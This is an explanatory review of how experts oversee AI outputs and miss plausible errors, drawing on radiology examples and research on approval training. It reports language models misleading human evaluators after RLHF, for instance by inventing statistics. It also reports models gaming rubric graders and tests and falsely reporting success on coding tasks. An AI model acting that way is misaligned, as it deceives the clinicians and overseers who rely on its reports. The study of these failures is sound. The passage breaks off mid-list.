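# Plausible AI errors and the experts who must catch them

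## What a plausible error is and how catching one is measured

AI systems draft radiology reports, suggest diagnoses and score medical images, and a clinician usually reads the output before anyone acts on it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as a change in the clinician's job from decision-maker to AI reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the model's output. An expert overseer is a person with domain training who has this duty. Their review protects patients only to the extent that they notice the model's errors, and some errors are much easier to notice than others.

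Two errors in radiology show the difference between an obvious error and a plausible one. In the first, an AI system drafts a CT report describing a normal left kidney in a patient who had that kidney removed years ago. A radiologist who knows the history rejects the sentence at once. (In *AI's Invisible Error*, a physician's essay, Sam uses the reverse case, a report that describes only one kidney in a patient the reader knows has two.) In the second, an AI system scores a mammogram one category too low. A colleague might have given the same score, and the radiologist can find the mistake only by going back to the image. Researchers in Milan deliberately made errors of the second kind for an experiment, with shifts that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes as "enough to be plausible, not enough to be obviously wrong".

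### Plausible, obvious and plausibility-optimised errors

The kidney sentence is an obvious error, which a competent reviewer can reject without checking the source. The mammogram score is a plausible error because it fits the norms of its field and so doesn't look wrong.

An AI score that is one category off on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) is unlikely to startle radiologists, because they already differ so much in how they use the categories. The American College of Radiology designed the system to standardise vocabulary, reduce variability between reports and tie findings to recommendations (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026, *BI-RADS v2025*). Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images or earlier ones for comparison, and category 6 means that a biopsy has already proved cancer. Most decisions depend on the categories between them, for which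 Schijf and Smithuis, in *BI-RADS v2025 Manual*, list routine screening for 1 and 2, follow-up for 3, and biopsy for 4 and 5. Category 3 is meant for findings with at most a 2% likelihood of cancer and should be a small part of any practice, but the radiologist Destounis told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that many of her colleagues find it running at 20% or 30%.

A one-step shift looks equally plausible at several points on the scale, but its severity varies a great deal. If the system scores a 2 as a 1, the woman stays in routine screening either way. If it scores a 4 as a 3, she gets a follow-up appointment instead of a biopsy, and any cancer has more time to grow.

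Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration, treat plausibility and impact as separate dimensions of an error in *Hallucinations in medical devices*. They reserve the word "hallucination" for errors above some threshold of plausibility, whether harmful or benign. In one of their CT images, the limited tilt of the scanner left streaks that any reader can see and trace to the machine. In another, an AI model that sharpened a low-resolution scan added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient did not have. They count both errors as impactful, but the AI model's additions became evident only beside a reference image made from complete data. They conclude that an AI device could make fewer harmful errors than a conventional one and still leave patients worse off, if its errors get past the usual checks.

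Whether an error is plausible or obvious also depends on who is reviewing it and what information they have. Granstedt and colleagues note that a false diagnosis in a summary of a patient's record will look right to everyone except a doctor who knows that patient well. Even the kidney sentence could get past a locum who had never met the patient and saw only the text of the report.

If researchers call an error plausible because reviewers missed it, the claim that reviewers miss plausible errors more often is true by definition. Researchers therefore have to determine how plausible each error is beforehand, for instance by having other experts rate it or by creating the errors according to a rule, as the Milan group did.

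A plausibility-optimised error is a plausible error that exists because training or selection rewarded outputs for looking right. The term describes how an error arose, so a reviewer who sees only a wrong score cannot tell whether it applies. A random slip could have produced the same score. The origin affects which errors to expect next, because random slips include both obvious and plausible ones, while a process that selects for approval may remove the obvious ones and leave the rest.

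Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that raises this worry most directly. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly. The ratings stand in for correctness, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who rate under time limits overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. A model can therefore raise its score by being right more often or, without anyone intending it, by looking right more often, and the score does not distinguish the two.

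### Automation bias and scalable oversight

Reviewers can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how an error looks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching and judging for oneself; AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workloads. It produces errors of commission, in which a reviewer does something wrong because the AI suggested it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs as a result. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses something because the AI didn't flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers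 an experiment in which radiologists found fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine, and the plausibility of an error can each explain why a reviewer missed it, and they can also act together. A reviewer who deferred completely would sign even a report that described an extra kidney. But someone who never deferred to the AI could examine an ambiguous image closely and still accept a wrong BI-RADS (breast imaging) score.

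Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they cannot reliably judge unaided. One common approach is to have a second AI system check the first. Researchers in this field often have in mind future systems whose work exceeds human expertise, but a plausible error can create the same difficulty earlier, in tasks the overseer could do well alone.

### Counting catches and false alarms

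Suppose a radiologist reviews 100 AI-drafted reports, of which 20 are wrong. She flags 12 of the wrong ones and 4 of the 80 correct ones. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she flags or corrects, is 12/20, or 60%. Her miss rate is the other 40%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly flags, is 4/80, or 5%. Her review lowers the share of wrong reports from 20% to just under 10%, since 8 of the 84 reports she passes are wrong.

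The follow rate is the share of wrong AI suggestions that a reviewer adopts. If the radiologist signs the eight wrong reports unchanged, her follow rate is 8/20, the same 40% as her miss rate. The two rates can differ when reviewers give their own answers. For example, a reviewer who rejects the AI's category 2 and chooses 3, when 4 was correct, has not followed the AI but is still wrong.

A follow rate can also overstate the AI's influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, though some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this by counting only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's, so a final decision that matches the AI's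 means the person changed their mind.

Papers name their measures differently, which makes results easy to misread. *Beyond AI advice* uses "false alarm rate" for the rate at which people accept wrong advice, which is close to a follow rate. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, which is a miss rate.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. A reviewer who flags all 100 reports catches every error but doesn't help anyone tell the flawed reports from the sound ones. A reviewer who flags 60% of the reports at random will, on average, catch 60% of the errors, the same share as the radiologist, but will also flag 48 of the 80 sound reports, compared with her 4.

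Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two abilities that a catch rate mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach and treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong; a plausible error, in these terms, is one that offers few cues. The theory turns the two rates into two numbers:

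- sensitivity, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- criterion, c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before flagging an output, and is lower for a more suspicious reviewer. The radiologist who catches 60% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. A second radiologist who catches 83% of errors with a 17% false alarm rate also has a d′ of about 1.9, so he is no better at telling good reports from bad. His c is about zero, which means he catches more errors by flagging on weaker evidence.

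*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a catch rate alone can mislead. In its experiment, five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. The review that exposed the violation was always on display. The catch rate never fell below 99% for any model, and 98% of the catches named the requirement at fault. The researchers also varied the detail of the account that came with each recommendation, describing how it had been checked. As these accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the sound recommendations to rejecting 96%. Human experts may behave quite differently, but measuring only their catches would also miss any sound work they wrongly reject.

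### The clean test and three things that can spoil it

A clean test of whether experts miss plausible errors more often would use the same reviewers and cases and vary only the plausibility of the error. Suppose a mammogram shows an irregular, spiculated mass (one with lines radiating from it), which calls for a biopsy. Half the radiologists receive an AI draft that describes an oval mass with clean borders and puts it in category 3. The other half receive a draft that describes the mass correctly but also puts it in category 3. Both drafts give the same wrong score, and the patient would miss the same biopsy if either were accepted, but only in the second does the description visibly contradict the score. Across many cases, each radiologist would see both kinds of error, mixed with sound drafts, and never see the same case twice. Because the two kinds of error are mixed together, they share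 one false alarm rate, and a difference between their catch rates cannot come from a reviewer being more suspicious in one session than in another.

Such a test has to hold three other things fixed, since each of them can pass for an effect of plausibility.

Case difficulty is the most obvious of them. An AI system's plausible errors tend to fall on hard cases, such as a small mass in dense breast tissue, which hides masses from people as well. A reader who misses the AI's error there might have missed the mass without AI. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people image sequences in which a simulated AI had marked the people near railway tracks. She rotated matched scenes between conditions so that no condition had easier scenery. Participants rated the AI's performance at 95 out of 100 when it marked everyone, 66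 when it missed someone hard to see and 54 when it missed someone in plain view. But "plausible" here meant harder to see, so the study could not separate plausibility from difficulty. It also measured laypeople's opinion of the AI rather than how often experts catch its errors.

Error frequency may also affect how many errors reviewers miss, and it is easier to overlook. Suppose one system makes one error per 100 reports, almost always a plausible one, and another makes 20, often absurd ones. If reviewers miss a larger share of the first system's errors, the cause may be that the errors are plausible or that people watch less closely when errors are rare. An experimenter can separate these explanations by putting the same number of errors in each set of reports.

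Trust in the system is harder to hold constant, because errors change it. Müller notes from earlier research that people tend to distrust a detector that fails on images they find easy. A few absurd errors therefore put a reviewer on guard, while plausible ones leave trust intact. In a hospital this may be one of the main ways plausible errors do damage, and a manager measuring that damage would have no reason to exclude it. But it is a different effect from the difficulty of recognising a particular error, and only a study design that equalises trust can separate the two. Mixing both kinds of error in one randomly ordered set mostly achieves this.

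Comparing how often experts overturn wrong advice from AI and from humans does not by itself explain why the rates differ. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second radiologist overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from a human. The radiologists may have trusted the AI less, or its mistakes may have looked stranger to them.

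Most studies of experts and AI compare wrong advice with right advice or with none, rather than believable errors with obvious ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 came with a wrong BI-RADS category. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the experiment on missed cancers, which compared readers with and without AI on 60 mammograms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, included studies of clinicians' performance mainly on the basis of whether they compared assisted with unassisted clinicians. These designs can measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does. But when every wrong suggestion is believable, a high follow rate doesn't show whether the radiologists would have followed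 an absurd suggestion less often.

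## The theoretical argument: selecting for approval leaves the errors reviewers miss

Reviewers remove the errors they notice, so the errors that remain tend to be hard to notice. If a developer trains a model on the reviewers' verdicts, the training applies the same selection to what the model writes next. This selection effect is the theoretical reason to expect approval training to produce plausible errors, and it works even if the model has no aim of deceiving anyone.

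### The selection model

Suppose an AI system makes several types of error. Type i accounts for a share pᵢ of all its errors, and reviewers catch an error of that type with probability dᵢ. The number of type-i errors that survive review is then proportional to:

- pᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)

Suppose also that training reduces each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers caught it, and that the reviewers then check a new batch. After n rounds of review and training, the amount of type i left is proportional to pᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)ⁿ. Every type that reviewers ever catch becomes rarer, but those they catch least often (low dᵢ) shrink most slowly, so their share of the remaining errors grows.

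Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in a large batch of radiology reports, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are plausible. If radiologists catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones, they catch 78 errors (72 obvious and 6 plausible) and miss 22 (8 obvious and 14 plausible). Plausible errors make up a fifth of the AI's errors but almost two-thirds of those the radiologists miss.

The next batch depends on how training affects the errors that the radiologists caught. Training might remove them all, teach the model to make them in a plausible form, or remove some and make the rest plausible.

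| Effect of training | Errors the AI makes | Errors radiologists miss | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 22 | 78% |
| Removes every error they caught | 22 | about 11 | about 52% |
| Turns a quarter of the caught obvious errors into plausible ones and removes the other caught errors | 40 | about 23 | about 42% |
| Turns every obvious error into a plausible one | 100 | 70 | 30% |

The catch rate falls in all of these cases, so a falling catch rate alone does not show greater harm. When training removes the caught errors, the number that get through halves, but a hospital that tracked only its radiologists' catch rate would think things had got worse. The mixed case can look like progress because the AI makes 60% fewer errors, but slightly more errors get through than before. Telling these cases apart requires counting errors without relying on the reviewers, for instance by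 comparing reports with later biopsy results.

Whether training removes an error or disguises it probably depends in part on whether the model can do the task. Training makes approved outputs more likely, so it can make correct answers more common if the model sometimes produces them. If the model never does, only wrong answers that convince reviewers can win approval. It also matters how likely errors are to be caught. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that adding a lie detector to the rating process could produce either honest models or models that evaded the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector caught.

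The example also assumes that the people who rate outputs during training and the experts who later oversee the model miss the same errors. Suppose instead that the radiologist using the finished system catches 80% of plausible errors, while the raters caught only 30%. Before training, she would miss 12 of the 100 errors. If training removes the errors the raters caught, she misses about 4 of the remaining 22, and her catch rate falls only from 88% to 84%. If training makes every obvious error plausible, she misses 20. Even then she does far better than the raters, so evidence that a model has learned to produce errors that get past its raters does not by itself show that they will get past specialists to the same degree. The argument is strongest where raters and overseers share blind spots, or where the overseers are as short of time as the raters were.

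### Goodhart's law applied to human approval

The selection argument is a case of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wen and colleagues apply the law to human approval and point to two gaps a model could exploit, one between correctness and the hurried human ratings used to measure it, and one between those ratings and the automatic score that approximates them during training.

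A model can exploit the gap between the automatic score and human ratings, but people usually notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model rewarded on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. It scored well with summaries that people could barely read, so a reviewer would have rejected them. The gap between human ratings and correctness is more dangerous because the reviewer is mistaken. It is also harder to exploit, since the model trains on the automatic score and never observes human judgement directly, so whatever raises the score must also mislead people. Wen and colleagues expected that it often would, because the score reproduces people's weaknesses along with their good judgement, and they tested this with human evaluators.

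Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the selection argument a mathematical form. They treat RLHF (training on human ratings) as a reweighting of the outputs that the model could already produce. An output with reward r has its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where β is the strength of the optimisation. For any trait that an output either has (g = 1) or lacks (g = 0), they prove that:

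- change in the trait's frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Both the covariance and Z, the average of e^(βr), are taken over the original model's outputs. A trait therefore spreads if it is over-represented among highly rewarded outputs, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. If the original model never shows the trait, the covariance is zero and training of this idealised kind cannot create it. Under weak optimisation, comparing the average reward of outputs with and without the trait is enough to predict whether it spreads. Under strong optimisation, a few outputs with extreme rewards can dominate the result and even reverse the direction of change, so a rare wrong answer that raters find exceptionally convincing could become common if a developer optimises hard enough.

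They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others.

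Sycophantic errors differ from plausible ones, but the two overlap when the reviewer shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. If they are right, a radiologist would be especially likely to approve a draft report that confirms their own mistaken first impression.

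In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a closely related result, the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread under natural selection. If a training step multiplies each output's probability by a factor ω, and s is the amount of a trait that anyone can read off the output, then the average of s changes by Cov(ω, s). The radiology example follows the same equation if ω is an error's chance of surviving review relative to that of the average error. In that case, ω is about 3.2 for plausible errors and 0.45 for obvious ones. Its covariance with plausibility is about 0.44, which equals the rise in the plausible share from 20% to 64%.

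### Five reasons to expect errors that are harder to spot

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, extend the selection argument to AI agents that do scientific work. The authors, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents carry out more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work. Their worry is that much of it consists of judgement calls, such as how much an experiment reveals about behaviour outside the laboratory, on which human judges are systematically unreliable. They give five reasons to expect errors in this research to be harder to find than errors in human research:

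- Developers train the agents for human approval to a greater extent than anything shapes human research, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents make "alien" mistakes that do not resemble human ones, and reviewers may struggle to recognise them.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate human researchers.
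- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which hides connections between studies and pushes reviewers to read quickly.
- Some of the agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case no human reviewer can find the error.

Only the point about approval is the selection argument. Haste makes reviewers less likely to catch errors of every type, and reviewers can't catch errors in an argument that nobody can follow, even without selection.

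Correlated mistakes can mislead a reviewer who checks each study competently. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten studies rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. A hospital that uses one AI to check another would face a similar problem if both were trained on the same data.

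Bowkis and colleagues argue about future systems, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. But some of the behaviour they cite is relevant to the difference between removing errors and disguising them. When developers set impossible coding tasks, where a model could only appear to succeed, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

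How far their reasoning applies to medicine depends partly on how errors are later discovered. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiment and new theory forced them to abandon the idea. Safety research may not get that chance, because a wrong assessment would be tested only by releasing a dangerous system. Radiology is somewhere in between. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and the hospital can learn from it, but that does little to help the patient.

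### Human blind spots and alien mistakes

Two of the five reasons seem to conflict. Approval training should leave errors that reviewers tend to miss. But alien mistakes are ones that people would not make, so one might expect reviewers to notice them, as they would notice a third kidney in a CT report.

An alien mistake may still look plausible to a reviewer, as an example from Bowkis and colleagues shows. A research agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, and saves the test as "scheming_test.py". The model under test may read the filename, detect the test and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to give the test away like this. Yet a descriptive filename is good programming practice, so a reviewer who checks the code and statistics has no reason to question it. The AI model that added loops of bowel to a patient's CT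 scan made the same kind of error. No radiologist would draw in extra bowel, but the result looked like anatomy.

Approval training acts on how an error looks to the rater, whatever its origin. It would tend to remove the alien mistakes that startle people and leave the ones where nobody looks. The two reasons are therefore compatible, and together they predict that reviewers will miss some of a model's surviving errors because they would have made the same mistake, and others because they never thought to check.

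The distinction matters more for remedies. If a radiologist accepts a wrong score because she would have given it herself, a second radiologist with the same training may well accept it too. But one warning about leaked filenames could be enough for reviewers to catch them every time. Warnings have limits, though. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can infer who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognize a test from details that no reviewer would think to put on a checklist. The theory does not establish which group of errors is larger.

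### Imitation of fluent text

A language model can make plausible errors even before developers collect any ratings of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that this stage creates pressure towards plausible falsehoods even if the text contains no errors. The model learns grammar, spelling and polite phrasing because they recur constantly. But a particular person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear once or never, so the model can produce a well-formed sentence about it without having learned the date.

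Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can sort them into valid and invalid by treating those above some threshold as valid. Where the training data give no basis for telling a true birthday from a false one, this classifier will do badly, and a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text must then give substantial probability to false statements. With a small correction for how well the probabilities match, and provided that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, the relationship is roughly:

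- rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in classifying statements as valid or invalid

In a simplified setting, a model's rate of false statements is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives an example of such errors. The researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three got it wrong. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave equally believable titles. Anyone in the field would accept these as dissertation titles, and only someone who looked up the record would know that they were wrong.

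A similar imbalance probably exists for an AI that drafts radiology reports, although the birthday bound does not apply directly because the AI has the patient's image to work from. Standard phrases and the order of a report's sections recur across thousands of examples, while each patient's combination of findings may be close to unique. A model can therefore learn to write in a radiologist's style well before it can read images as well as a radiologist does.

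In the selection model, imitation affects the starting shares, pᵢ. A model trained on expert text may make mostly plausible errors before anyone rates its outputs. To show that approval training caused a system's plausible errors, researchers therefore have to compare the same model before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did.

Fluency can also affect how people review. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. They observed that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, so well-formed wrong answers passed as credible. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so the result cannot be attributed to density alone.

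Approval training can also correct errors learned through imitation. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods have reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits the selection model, since raters are likely to catch a well-known myth, which they can recognise or look up. They would be much less likely to notice a wrong detail about an obscure drug interaction.

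### Training on checkable answers

The strongest reply to the selection argument is that developers need not train on approval. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the reward on that check, so a convincing wrong answer gets no more reward than an absurd one. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining these rewards with feedback on individual reasoning steps, describes verifiable rewards as reliable and hard to game as long as the checker is trustworthy. Shapira and colleagues add that if a verifiable reward does favour wrong answers, someone has specified it badly, whereas a reward learned from people's preferences can favour wrong answers because those people did. Parts of medicine could use similar checks. For example, a developer can train a mammogram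 classifier against biopsy results instead of radiologists' opinions of its scores.

Checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unexamined. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports on a small model trained on final answers alone and tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The researchers counted how many problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. When they also required valid reasoning, the score was much lower and levelled off at around 64 attempts. This kind of training does nothing to discourage plausible errors in an AI's explanations, which would matter to a clinician who relies on the explanation as well as the diagnosis.

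Marking answers right or wrong also encourages bluffing. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers who choose models by such scores will favour the one that guesses. If each wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

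Training that rewards only correct answers can even teach a model to defer to bad advice. Soubki and colleagues gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. In later tests, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. Agreeing often led to the right answer, so training reinforced agreement even though the reward did not depend on it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. If a clinician shared a mistaken first impression with such a model, the model could appear to confirm it.

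Many tasks have no answer key. Some developers hope that skill gained on checkable problems will carry over to these tasks, though Bowkis and colleagues doubt it. They accept that models have become good at writing, which no program can mark, but they attribute this to people being able to judge writing fairly reliably. That explanation gives no reason to expect similar progress where human judgement is unreliable.

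Another approach is to have a second AI grade each answer against a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. This selects for the AI's approval instead of a human's, so it still leaves the errors that the grader misses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models exploit checkable rewards mostly by gaming explicit rules, but exploit AI graders in subtler ways, including flattery, self-praise and length.

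Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a model against one AI grader and used three stronger AI judges to check its verdicts. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the model's newly credited rubric items all three judges rejected. With a weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Typical grading mistakes included giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement and accepting a related concept in place of the right one. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A higher catch rate therefore kept the problem from growing, as the selection model would predict, though the AI judges can also be wrong.

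The strong grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gains were mostly in completeness, because the rubrics largely rewarded answers for mentioning things, and that factual correctness and relevance declined.

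## Training experiments: does optimising for approval make errors harder to catch?

Theory doesn't settle whether training a model on approval removes its errors or disguises them. Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test. They compared how many of a model's wrong answers people caught before and after such training, and found a large effect. Other researchers later reviewed the study's code and found faults that change what the result means.

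### The same model before and after training

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: true correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and an automatic score that stands in for that verdict. The model learns only from the automatic score, called the training reward, because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. QuALITY has questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS has programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

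The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to answer the questions and a version of DeepSeek Coder to write the programs. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Each was first trained to imitate good examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific scorer trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other came from a general scorer trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

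The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a scorer, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. This crude rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

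Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dismissed other recruits for carelessness, cheating or blind agreement with the model, and they paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators were not professionals reviewing work in their own field, although the paper calls them experts. The QuALITY evaluators also had time to read only perhaps a fifth of a typical passage.

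The design is otherwise close to a clean test. The researchers calculated miss rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions could not explain a higher miss rate after training. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer and never saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
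|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific scorer | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general scorer | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while the miss rate rose by 18 to 24 points. The overall share of wrong verdicts also rose each time, which is hard to explain by leniency alone, because more lenient evaluators would also accept more right answers, offsetting many of their extra mistakes. With the task-specific scorer, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

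The evaluators had not stopped trying. QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more tests for it. Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the QuALITY evaluators, depending on the scorer, and for nine of the ten programmers. The programming result comes from only ten people, however, and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

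### How the wrong answers came to look right

Before reinforcement learning, many of the QuALITY model's bad arguments were easy to reject. It might start by defending answer A and end up supporting B, or use an irrelevant quotation. After training, it stuck to one answer and backed it with evidence that fitted but was invented or selective. In an argument about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model had made the same kind of mistake before training, but less convincingly.

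A program can look better to an evaluator while being less correct. In one pair, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's own check, while the later one passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model also became less likely to make the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Some of this effect may come from code that was hard to read rather than code that looked correct. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who could not follow them fell back on simple tests, the same kind of check that the training reward imitated. A senior engineer might have rejected such code as unreadable without finding the bug.

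Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose far less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

They then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. An existing method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. A detector that catches deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss flaws that arise as a by-product of training.

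### The faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment and began by running the original code. They posted their findings in December 2025 and later published them in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. What first made them suspicious was that their trained QuALITY models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of answers. When they looked for the cause, they found that the models lacked information they needed:

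- **QuALITY, the model in training.** The code cut each story to roughly its first 480 tokens. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to compare the full and shortened versions, judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories did not contain enough to settle the question.
- **QuALITY, the scorers.** Neither scorer saw the story during reinforcement learning, and the task-specific scorer had not seen it while learning to score either. They could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.
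- **APPS.** The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

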